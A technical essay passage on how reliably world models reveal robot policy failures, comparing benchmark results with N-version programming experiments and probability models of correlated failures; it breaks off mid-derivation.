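AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

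$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_S > q_F) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q_S = q_F).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The three measures can disagree. In this invented example, four action sequences share a start, two of them succeed in reality and two fail.

| World model | Predictions for the two successes | Predictions for the two failures | Optimism | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts failure for everything | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
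| Predicts success for everything | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separates them well | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Right order, but far too high | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 1 |

The first model has the lowest optimism in the table and never misses a failure, but it is useless because it would reject a sound policy as readily as a faulty one. The gap and AUROC both show this. The last model has a perfect AUROC, yet a tester who treats any prediction above 0.5 as a success will count four successes. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it is more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether a single policy is sound.

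When every prediction is 0 or 1, the gap is the share of real successes that the world model shows as successes minus the share of real failures that it shows as successes, and AUROC equals $(1 + \text{gap})/2$.

### Altered actions with unchanged outcomes

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a world model can fit them well by completing whatever task the first frame suggests. The model can then show success for actions that should fail, which *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls optimism bias. This is the optimism defined above, with each rollout counted as a success or a failure.

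The benchmark tests for optimism bias by taking action sequences that succeed, keeping the first frame and altering the actions in one of six ways. One alteration halves the commands to the gripping hand from 40% of the way through. Another cuts them to 2% while the robot is carrying the object. The others open the hand too early, shake the arms during contact, tilt the wrists or make the arm overshoot by 30%. Each world model generates one video from the original actions and one from the altered actions. A vision-language model then compares seven late frames from the two videos. If it finds the object in the same place or state in most of them, the benchmark counts a case of optimism bias.

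The test covered 12 model configurations, six of which received motor commands, as they would from a policy. These six showed a changed outcome for between 12.8% and 48.7% of the altered actions, and five of them were below 25%. The other six received instructions in words and scored between 30.8% and 87.2%. Their test was easier because the instructions often revealed the failure. In one instruction, the robot lets go of an apple before reaching the crate.

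Further training on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot made two DreamDojo models much better at showing success but no better at showing failure. In the smaller model, task completion under normal actions rose from 14% to 92%, while the share of altered actions that changed the outcome fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. In the larger model, task completion rose from 18% to 92%, while the share of altered actions that changed the outcome stayed at 12.8%.

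It is less certain how many of these cases are false successes. Yang and colleagues assume the altered actions would fail because of how they built them, but nobody executed those actions. The vision-language model also compares the altered rollout with the original rollout, not with the goal. A model that completes only 14% of tasks will often fail in both videos, and if the failures look alike, the benchmark counts them as optimism. Random differences between two rollouts can also count as preserved failures, so the drop for the smaller DreamDojo may partly reflect steadier video. The samples also look small. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per model and a drop from 19 cases to 9.

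The scorer also works less well on some models. For Happy Horse, a closed commercial model, it caught only a third of the cases that human annotators marked as optimism bias, so the model's score of 56.4% is probably too favourable.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had three annotators watch rollouts from 160 altered action sequences and look for physically impossible events, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it. The model produced implausible interactions in 48% of the rollouts after ordinary training on recorded trajectories, and in 6% after a second training stage. On recorded actions, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 22.7 and 23.1 decibels on a standard measure of pixel error, so a developer who tested only on recordings would hardly have noticed the difference. This method doesn't need a real outcome for comparison, but it can't catch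 a prediction that is plausible but wrong.

### Failure reasons, stages and boundaries

A world model can also show that a policy fails but get the failure wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this in WorldFailBench by running the same policies in closed loop in world models and in a reference environment. Most of their results come from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot, where they ran five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks. They fine-tuned seven published world models on the same expert data, then started each imagined rollout from the first image of a reference run.

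Two experts sorted the failures into planning failures, where the robot chooses the wrong target or does things in the wrong order, and execution failures, where it attempts the right step but does it badly, for instance by dropping a mug. The world models' rates for each type were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, whereas two sets of simulator runs differed by only 6. On a real humanoid robot, five of the six models tested had smaller errors than on RoboTwin, and the two best were off by about 9 points, though on just two tasks.

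The world models did worse at showing where in a task a policy fails. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's rollouts, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on those rollouts would try to improve placing, even though grasping was the main problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the world models respond to the scene changes that make a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and looked for pairs of neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. Selecting large differences from only ten runs per condition favours differences due to chance, so they fixed a list of 60 pairs and remeasured the real success rates with new runs. They then ran the same policy ten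 times per condition in each world model.

The best model for each kind of change identified the less reliable condition in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Repeated simulator runs agreed at least 95% of the time. The world model understated the size of the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

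The 95.2% figure is less striking than it sounds, because any error counts as an understatement where the real rate falls from 100% to 0%. The 420 comparisons also aren't independent, since all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs. The size of the errors is more informative. On average, the predicted change was wrong by 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and the kind of change, compared with 2 points or less for repeated simulator runs.

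A world model can understate a change without being optimistic, by showing failure in both conditions. This happened on LIBERO, a simulator of a one-armed robot. Turning a book by another 10 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 70%, but three of the six world models tested there predicted 0% for both positions. In another LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a soup can in 18%, 36% and 26% of simulator runs, while the world model DreamDojo showed that failure in at least 98% of its rollouts for each policy.

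These world models didn't show too much success, even though they had trained on expert data. The closed loop may explain why. In MiraBench the actions are fixed, so the model can hide a failure just by drawing the usual ending. In WorldFailBench, the policy has to keep choosing actions from generated images, and a small error in the position of a can may make it miss. The same model could therefore hide real failures and also create false ones, so many failures in imagined rollouts don't show that it is good at revealing real ones.

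### Good correlations despite missed failures

World models look much better in other tests. Li and colleagues ran four policies in the RoboTwin simulator on three tasks, in two visual settings, with ten scenes for each combination. Of the 240 runs, 96 succeeded and 144 failed. They then gave the recorded action sequences to two world models, their own and the earlier Ctrl-World, and people judged the resulting videos without knowing which model had made them.

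| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Real successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Optimism | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| Gap | 68.4 points | 80.2 points |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Correlation with real success rates | 0.860 | 0.964 |

DreamTrue showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. These errors almost cancelled out, so its overall success rate was nearly correct. But someone using it to look for faults would still miss those 12 failures.

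The high correlations are compatible with missed failures for a similar reason. Let $s$ be a policy's real success rate, $d$ the share of its successes that the world model shows as successes, and $o$ the share of its failures that the model shows as successes. The predicted success rate is then

$$\hat{s} = d\,s + o\,(1-s) = o + (d-o)\,s.$$

If $o$ and $d$ are the same for every policy, this is a straight line whose intercept is the optimism and whose slope is the gap. Without sampling noise, any positive gap then gives a correlation of 1 and the correct ranking, however many failures the model misses. With $d = 1$ and $o = 0.5$, for example, policies with real success rates of 0%, 40% and 80% would appear to succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The ranking is correct even though half of each policy's failures appear as successes.

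The overestimate is

$$\hat{s} - s = o\,(1-s) - (1-d)\,s,$$

which is largest when $s = 0$ and shrinks as the policy improves. A weak policy has more failures that the model can mistake for successes, so its success rate is inflated most even if the model treats every policy's failures alike.

Both groups found this pattern. In Li and colleagues' test, the line fitted to Ctrl-World's predictions is at about 9% when the real success rate is zero and meets the real rate near 100%. Its slope is 0.92, well above the gap of 0.68, so $o$ and $d$ can't have been constant. The model must have made more errors in conditions where successes and failures were both common.

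Liu and colleagues ran checkpoints of a policy in closed loop on three LIBERO tasks. Ctrl-World and their own model before its final training stage both overestimated success, especially for the weaker checkpoints, which made the differences between them look smaller than they were. After the final stage, their model's estimates came much closer to the actual success rates.

They also compared individual recorded action sequences, of which 284 had succeeded in the simulator and 216 had failed. Ctrl-World had an AUROC of 0.610. Liu and colleagues' model improved from 0.712 to 0.849, which means that the share of success–failure pairs in the wrong order fell from about 29% to 15%. An alternative training method halved one standard measure of image error in the front camera's view, but its AUROC was 0.699, slightly below the starting point, so better images didn't guarantee a better ordering.

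The way a correlation is calculated also matters. Ctrl-World's correlation with real success rates in RoboTwin was 0.860 in Li and colleagues' test but only 0.173 in Zhang and colleagues' test. In the latter, the best of the seven models reached 0.597 and repeated simulator runs reached 0.942. Li and colleagues used recorded actions and pooled all the tasks, so a model could raise its correlation by showing that some tasks are harder than others. Zhang and colleagues ran the policies in closed loop, calculated the correlation within each task across only five policies, and then averaged the results. The versions of Ctrl-World may also have been trained differently. Zhang and colleagues' figure is more relevant to someone choosing a policy for a particular task, though it is noisy because there were only five policies per task.

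### Failures of skill and failures of goal

These results fit one part of the inheritance argument. Several world models predict success where the real action fails, and MiraBench's before-and-after comparison suggests that training on successes does not fix this and may make it worse. This is the error to expect in the bookshelf example, where no demonstration shows a book falling.

But most of the failures in these tests are slips, missed grasps and bad placements, and a policy with the wrong goal may make none of these errors. The robot that reached for a banana when told to pick up a brush was making a familiar movement towards a familiar object. A world model trained only on successful grasps might show that movement very well. Because such a model tends to show tasks being completed, it would then produce a video of the banana going into the bowl, and anyone who compared the video with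 the instruction would see the fault. However, some world models, including DreamTrue, receive the instruction as an input, which could bias the video towards the intended result.

Of this evidence, the planning failures in WorldFailBench come closest to wrong goals. In one example, a robot had to hit a block with a hammer. The policy moved straight to the block in the simulator, and Ctrl-World's rollout showed the same mistake. Across policies, however, only four of the seven world models tracked the frequency of planning failures better than the frequency of execution failures. The labels also describe what the robot visibly did, and reaching for the wrong object could come from a wrong goal or from poor object recognition.

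There is even less evidence about the effect of sharing training data. MiraBench uses altered recordings and no policy, so it can't show whether a world model and a policy fail on the same cases. Zhang and colleagues trained all their world models on the same expert data and never varied how much of it a policy had also seen. A world model trained on successful demonstrations that the policy never saw could be just as optimistic, because most robot datasets contain few failures. It would still be a poor checker, but its blind spots wouldn't come from shared training data.

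Liu and colleagues' results suggest that sharing some data with the policy may help. They trained their world model partly on rollouts from the policy under test, including its failures, and had it practice continuing from its own generated images. These two changes raised AUROC from 0.712 to 0.791 before they added their main method, but because they were made together, the contribution of the data is unclear. Recordings of a policy's mistakes also differ from the demonstrations that led to those mistakes, even though a developer might describe both as shared data.

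### A comparison that isolates sharing

To measure the effect of sharing training data, a researcher could build two datasets, A and B, with the same size, tasks and proportion of failures but different misleading correlations. In demonstrations of taking a book from a shelf, for example, the direction of the pull could correlate with the background colour in A and with the position of a lamp in B. The researcher would train a policy and a world model on each dataset, using the same policy architecture and the same world model architecture for both, and run both policies in the real world to collect their failures. The researcher would then test whether each world model shows the failures of each policy.

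Let $M_{AB}$ be the miss rate when the policy comes from A and the world model from B, meaning the share of that policy's real failures that the check does not reveal. The effect of sharing is

$$\frac{M_{AA} + M_{BB}}{2} - \frac{M_{AB} + M_{BA}}{2}.$$

Suppose the miss rates are 40% and 50% when the datasets match, and 30% and 20% when they don't. Sharing a dataset then raises the average miss rate by 20 percentage points, from 25% to 45%. If one policy's failures are harder to show, or one world model is worse overall, one matched and one unmatched miss rate rise by the same amount, so the difference between the averages stays the same, provided these effects are additive. The researcher would need to repeat the training with several random starting weights, because a single pair of networks could differ by chance.

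The experiment would also be worth running with two random halves of one ordinary dataset. Both halves would contain the same misleading correlations, so all four miss rates could be high and the difference close to zero. In that case, a developer would gain little by collecting new trajectories from the same source to train the world model.

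## What N-version programming found about separately written programs

Decades before anyone checked a policy in a world model, software engineers were asking whether separately made systems fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All N versions run on every input, and a voter selects the majority output.

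The promised gain depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. If all three fail on the same inputs, voting is no more reliable than running one version.

Some systems compare two versions without a vote. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' outputs differed. Supporters also saw comparison as an easy way to test software, because a tester could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and accept the output wherever the two matched, without working out the right answers.

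This use is the closest to checking a policy in a world model, because in both the tester treats the absence of visible trouble as evidence that nothing is wrong. It also has the same weakness, since a mistake that both versions make goes unnoticed. Knight and Leveson pointed this out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Two earlier experiments had assumed that agreement meant correctness, so they couldn't have detected shared mistakes.

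### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program checks simulated radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no outputs, including the intermediate results.

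The researchers took the specification from an earlier experiment and rewrote it to remove the ambiguities found there. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by email. They also gave everyone the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier experiment.

Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. The set differed for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all the versions. The programs that passed then ran on the same million random inputs. The researchers checked the outputs against a 28th version, the "gold program", which had already been through several million test cases. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's, or if it hit an error such as the square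 root of a negative number.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 0.07% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate $p_i$ and calculated the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input:

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

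They compared this with $K$, the number of inputs out of $n$ on which two or more versions really did fail:

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}.$$

With $K = 1{,}255$ and $n$ equal to a million, $z$ was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. That $z$ implies that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a tenth of the actual number. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their published rates, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one input in the million.

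The figures for individual pairs are more useful to someone choosing a checker. In each pair below, the two versions come from different universities.

| Version to be checked | Its failures | Version used as the checker | Its failures | Both fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 323 | 20 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 71 | 12 | 427 | 71 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 71 | 22 | 9,656 | 0 | 0.7 |

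Version 12 failed on all 71 inputs where version 7 failed, so it could have exposed those failures only by giving a different wrong output. Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment, failing more than twenty times as often as version 12, but it was right on all 71. A checker's overall failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will check a particular program.

### Shared mistakes and shared hard cases

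Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and in their preliminary analysis about half involved two or more versions. They describe two of these shared faults.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This would have worked with exact arithmetic, but cosines barely change near 0 degrees (those of 1 and 2 degrees differ by less than 0.0005), so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

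The other fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. So the same mistake can lead to many shared failures or hardly any, depending on the rest of the program. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than on the specification.

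Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different errors sometimes produced correlated failures, because some special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. The policy and the world model in the earlier bookshelf example would likewise make different mistakes on the same case. In the probability models that explain such results, the chance of failure varies from input to input.

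Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, and they left open whether the same would hold for other programs. They also said that this result didn't make N-version programming useless, only less reliable than it would be if failures were independent. The longest version had 1,004 lines, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees.

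### The critics

Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections at length.

Critics often complained that the programs had been tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance cases. They added that the versions in one UCLA experiment had failed on 27% of inputs, though they conceded that those inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. This is plausible, because a tester with the same misconception as the programmer won't think of the case that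 exposes it.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions in six languages, where only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that this counts faults, not failures, and that the experiment never tested whether the versions failed independently. They seem right, since different faults can make two versions fail on the same input, and versions with identical faults don't always fail together. They also argued that the UCLA versions had less room to differ because their 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's own six-page specification left the method open.

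Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that an N-version system produces a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson count a system as failed whenever it can't deliver the right output, no matter how its versions disagree. Their definition suits a flight computer, but Joseph's distinction matters more for testing, because two different wrong answers would alert the tester.

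According to the reply, a group led by NASA reached the same conclusion in a second experiment, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was a member of that group. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes the experiment, which used 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers from four universities.

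*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also covers an experiment with 20 versions, partly supports the critics. Fewer than 12% of the 61 distinct faults were positively correlated. Some shared faults appeared in as many as 14 versions, but most were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification that all the programmers worked from.

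### Coding agents and the same specification

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the 1986 specification, word for word, to AI systems that write software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations, each of which was asked to write one program. Forty-eight configurations produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance cases. Of the other 21, 12 didn't produce the required program and five wrote programs that crashed immediately, so most failed without giving any answers.

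On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected under independence. This 3.7-fold excess is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986, partly because one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected number. Among the Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 2.7 expected under independence.

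The main mistake was again geometrical. Two of the conditions concern the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, and if that triangle is long and flat, the circle through its corners can be far larger than necessary.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

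Both group figures can be reproduced exactly by assuming that 18 versions all fail on the same 419 inputs, one other pair fails together on 10 more, and no other failures are shared. Under that assumption, the 419 inputs account for about 157 of the average version's 387 failures and nearly all of the average group's 131. Voting therefore removed almost all the other failures, including those added by the one very bad version, but reduced the shared failures by only about a sixth.

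Among the versions that failed, changing the language or the agent did little to make their failures differ. Ron and colleagues checked how closely the failures matched in each pair where both versions failed at least once. Subtraction gives the figures for pairs in the same language.

| Pairs in which both versions failed | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
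| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |

This comparison leaves out the 27 versions that never failed, including all 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex. Those versions would have made the best checkers, so switching agents could help a great deal, but only if the new agent happened not to share the mistake.

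Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems right for two conditions about angles, because the specification can be read in two ways that differ slightly in borderline cases. The circle mistake looks more like the forgotten 180 degrees, since it is clear enough what it means for points to fit inside a circle. The agents' models may also share misconceptions because their training data overlaps, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible confounder.

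It is unclear how much of the overlap disappears when programmers work from different specifications. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing the 1986 and 2026 results, notes that people often blame the shared specification but reports no known published study of its effect. The closest study is an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used specifications in three different notations. It still produced 21 related faults, but one person had written all three specifications, so that person's misunderstandings could have reached every version.

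### Generated programs for 224 problems

The launch program is a single problem, and an unusually geometrical one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) cover far more ground in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 competition problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, independence predicts

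$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}$$

shared failures. Two programs that each fail three tests out of ten, for example, should share 0.9 on average. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than predicted, and on edge cases (such as inputs of the largest allowed size) the share rose to 71.8%. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess arises because a hard test defeats many programs at once. That does as much damage to a checker as any other kind of overlap.

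To measure the effect on voting, Nogueira and colleagues divided the reliability gained from a vote by the gain that independent failures would have allowed. This ratio was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so adding versions hardly raised it. The choice of models mattered most. For groups of three, using different models instead of one raised the ratio from 0.27 to 0.44. Mixing languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts from 0.41 to 0.44. Even the most reliable pairing of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of its stronger member alone.

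Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, which asks whether values in a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. They call this an illusion of diversity. The different failure patterns may still be useful to a tester, because programs that fail on different inputs can expose each other's failures even when the cause is the same.

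Many of the twelve models were small or dated by 2026, and the stronger ones shared fewer failures with the rest. But when a stronger model wrote several programs for the same problem, those programs still tended to fail together.

*Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* (Campos, 2026), a set of slides, suggests that mixing different kinds of author helps. It covers three programming problems, with about 19,000 programs by people and 49,500 by language models. It measures the reliability of pairs in which one correct program is enough, which is closer to checking than a majority vote is. Pairs of one human and one generated program were often more reliable than pairs of two human or two generated programs. The results are preliminary, and the gains from generated programs varied by problem.

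### From programs to a policy and a world model

When a developer checks a policy in a world model trained on the same trajectories, those trajectories take the place of the shared specification. They are a worse source in one respect, because no learner can tell from the original CoinRun levels whether the coin or the end wall matters, while a programmer with a good grasp of geometry could have avoided the 180-degree fault by reading the launch specification carefully. The CoinRun fault starts in the shared source, as did the two difficult faults in the 20-version experiment.

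The policy also influences what the world model has to predict. In an imagined rollout, the policy's mistakes can take the world model outside its training data. Each program in an N-version experiment gets the same inputs whatever the other programs do, so the software experiments may understate the problem in this respect.

All 27 students wrote the same function, so they could all forget the same case. A policy chooses a move and a world model predicts the next picture, so they are less likely to make an identical mistake. Campos's mixed pairs give some reason to expect less overlap between systems that differ this much. But Brilliant and colleagues found that different mistakes can still occur on the same hard cases.

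There is also no vote, and the outputs can't be compared directly because one is an action and the other an image. The tester sees only whether the imagined rollout looks like a failure, so Knight and Leveson's count of shared failures has no exact counterpart here. A world model can draw the background wrongly and still show the robot dropping a mug, in which case both systems have made an error but the policy's fault is easy to see. It can also get everything right except the moment when the mug falls, which hides the fault. The tester therefore needs the miss rate rather than a count of shared errors.

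The tenfold excess found in 1986 can't be applied to a policy and a world model either. It was possible because the programs rarely failed. If a world model goes wrong in 20% of situations, it can go wrong at most five times as often where the policy fails, since five times 20% is 100%. But the students' programs failed together even though the students worked separately, some of them 3,000 miles apart. A developer whose policy and world model share training data has even less reason to assume independence and multiply the two failure rates.

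## Calculating what a checker with shared failures is worth

A developer who checks a policy in a world model wants to know how often the policy will fail where the check showed nothing wrong. That rate is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{policy fails}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{policy fails}).$$

The second factor is the miss rate. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any policy and any check. The usual mistake is to use the world model's overall error rate instead of the miss rate, which is justified only if the two systems fail independently.

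Suppose the policy fails in 5% of situations and the world model mistakes failure for success, or success for failure, in 10%. If their errors are independent, undetected failures occur in 0.5% of situations. If the world model instead misses 90% of the policy's failures, undetected failures occur in 4.5% of situations, even though the world model's overall accuracy is the same.

| Out of 1,000 situations | Independent failures | 90% of failures missed |
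|---|---|---|
| Failures that the check misses | 5 | 45 |
| Failures that it reveals | 45 | 5 |
| Successes that it shows as failures | 95 | 55 |
| Successes that it shows as successes | 855 | 895 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 100 | 100 |
| Failure rate among situations that pass | 0.6% | 4.8% |

In the right-hand column, a situation that passes the check is almost as likely to end in failure as an unchecked one. If the checker is run on 100 randomly chosen situations, the chance that it finds none of the policy's failures is 1% with independent failures and 61% with the high miss rate.

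Overall accuracy puts only a loose limit on the miss rate. A world model that gives wrong verdicts in 10% of situations could have a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. Even one that is wrong in only 2% could miss 40% of this policy's failures.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately written programs can fail on the same input. They treated a program as a random draw from all the programs a development process could have produced. Each policy trained from new random starting weights is such a draw. The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input $x$.

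For a policy that acts in closed loop, $x$ has to be a whole starting situation, because the policy's own actions affect every later frame. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) similarly treats the whole course of an emergency as one input to a nuclear reactor's protection system.

Now draw two versions separately. On a given input, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs $X$ that occur in use gives

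$$E[\theta(X)^2] = \bigl(E[\theta(X)]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)),$$

which is the definition of variance, rearranged. The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence, and the second is the excess. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Independence is therefore the best case in this model, and an unlikely one.

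If one version serves as a check on the other, dividing by the average failure rate gives the miss rate, as Popov and Littlewood (2004) show in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[\theta(X)] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))}{E[\theta(X)]}.$$

The miss rate is higher than the average failure rate because a failure of the first version is evidence that the input is hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

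With more uneven difficulty the effect is much larger. Let the difficulty be 0.01 on 95% of inputs and 0.8 on the other 5%, which might be CoinRun levels with the coin off the policy's usual route. Then

$$E[\theta] = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.0495,$$

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.95 \times 0.01^2 + 0.05 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.0321.$$

If the failures were independent, the joint rate would be $0.0495^2 \approx 0.00245$. The real rate is about 13 times that. The miss rate is 65%, compared with the 5% expected under independence.

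The size of the excess can be misleading, though. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input makes more than 10% of the versions fail. With their numbers, the formula gives a joint failure rate about 145 times higher than under independence, but a miss rate of only 3%, so one version would still be a good check on another. The ratio is large because failures are rare, as they were in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

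Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, derive a limit that needs only one number. If no input has a difficulty above $\theta_{\max}$, then $\theta(x)^2 \le \theta_{\max}\,\theta(x)$ everywhere, and averaging gives

$$E[\theta(X)^2] \le \theta_{\max}\,E[\theta(X)].$$

The miss rate is therefore at most $\theta_{\max}$, whatever mix of inputs occurs in use. In an example with about 3,000 programs that people wrote for a simple mathematical problem, the difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, so one program would miss at most 23% of another's failures on average.

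Bishop and Strigini say that the difficulty function is normally impossible to estimate for real projects, because nobody commissions the same program hundreds of times. The function is easier to estimate for trained systems, since a developer can retrain a small policy from twenty random starts and count how many of the resulting policies fail in a given situation. But if nearly every run produces a policy that ignores the coin, $\theta_{\max}$ is close to 1 and the limit is uninformative.

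### Checkers with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's formula fits two policies from the same training process better than it fits a policy and a world model. Popov and Strigini (2010) point out in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* that researchers have mostly studied symmetric arrangements, although the most popular ones in practice are asymmetric, with one part doing the work and another detecting its errors. A policy and its checker are asymmetric in this way.

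Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the two versions to come from different processes. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a policy from process A fails in situation $x$. For the checker, the failure that matters is hiding a failure of the policy, so let $\theta_B(x)$ be the probability that a checker from process B would do that in situation $x$. If the two developments are separate, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$, and averaging gives

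$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance becomes Eckhardt and Lee's variance when the two systems have identical difficulty functions. If the functions differ, the covariance can be negative, in which case the systems fail together less often than independent systems would.

Take the same policy as before, with a difficulty of 0.01 on the common inputs and 0.8 on the rare ones. Give it a checker with a difficulty of 0.05 on the common inputs and 0.01 on the rare ones. The joint rate is

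$$0.95 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.000875,$$

against a product of $0.0495 \times 0.048 \approx 0.00238$. The checker fails nearly as often as the policy on average, but its miss rate is below 2%.

Writing the miss rate as a weighted average makes the reason clearer. If $Q(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in use, then

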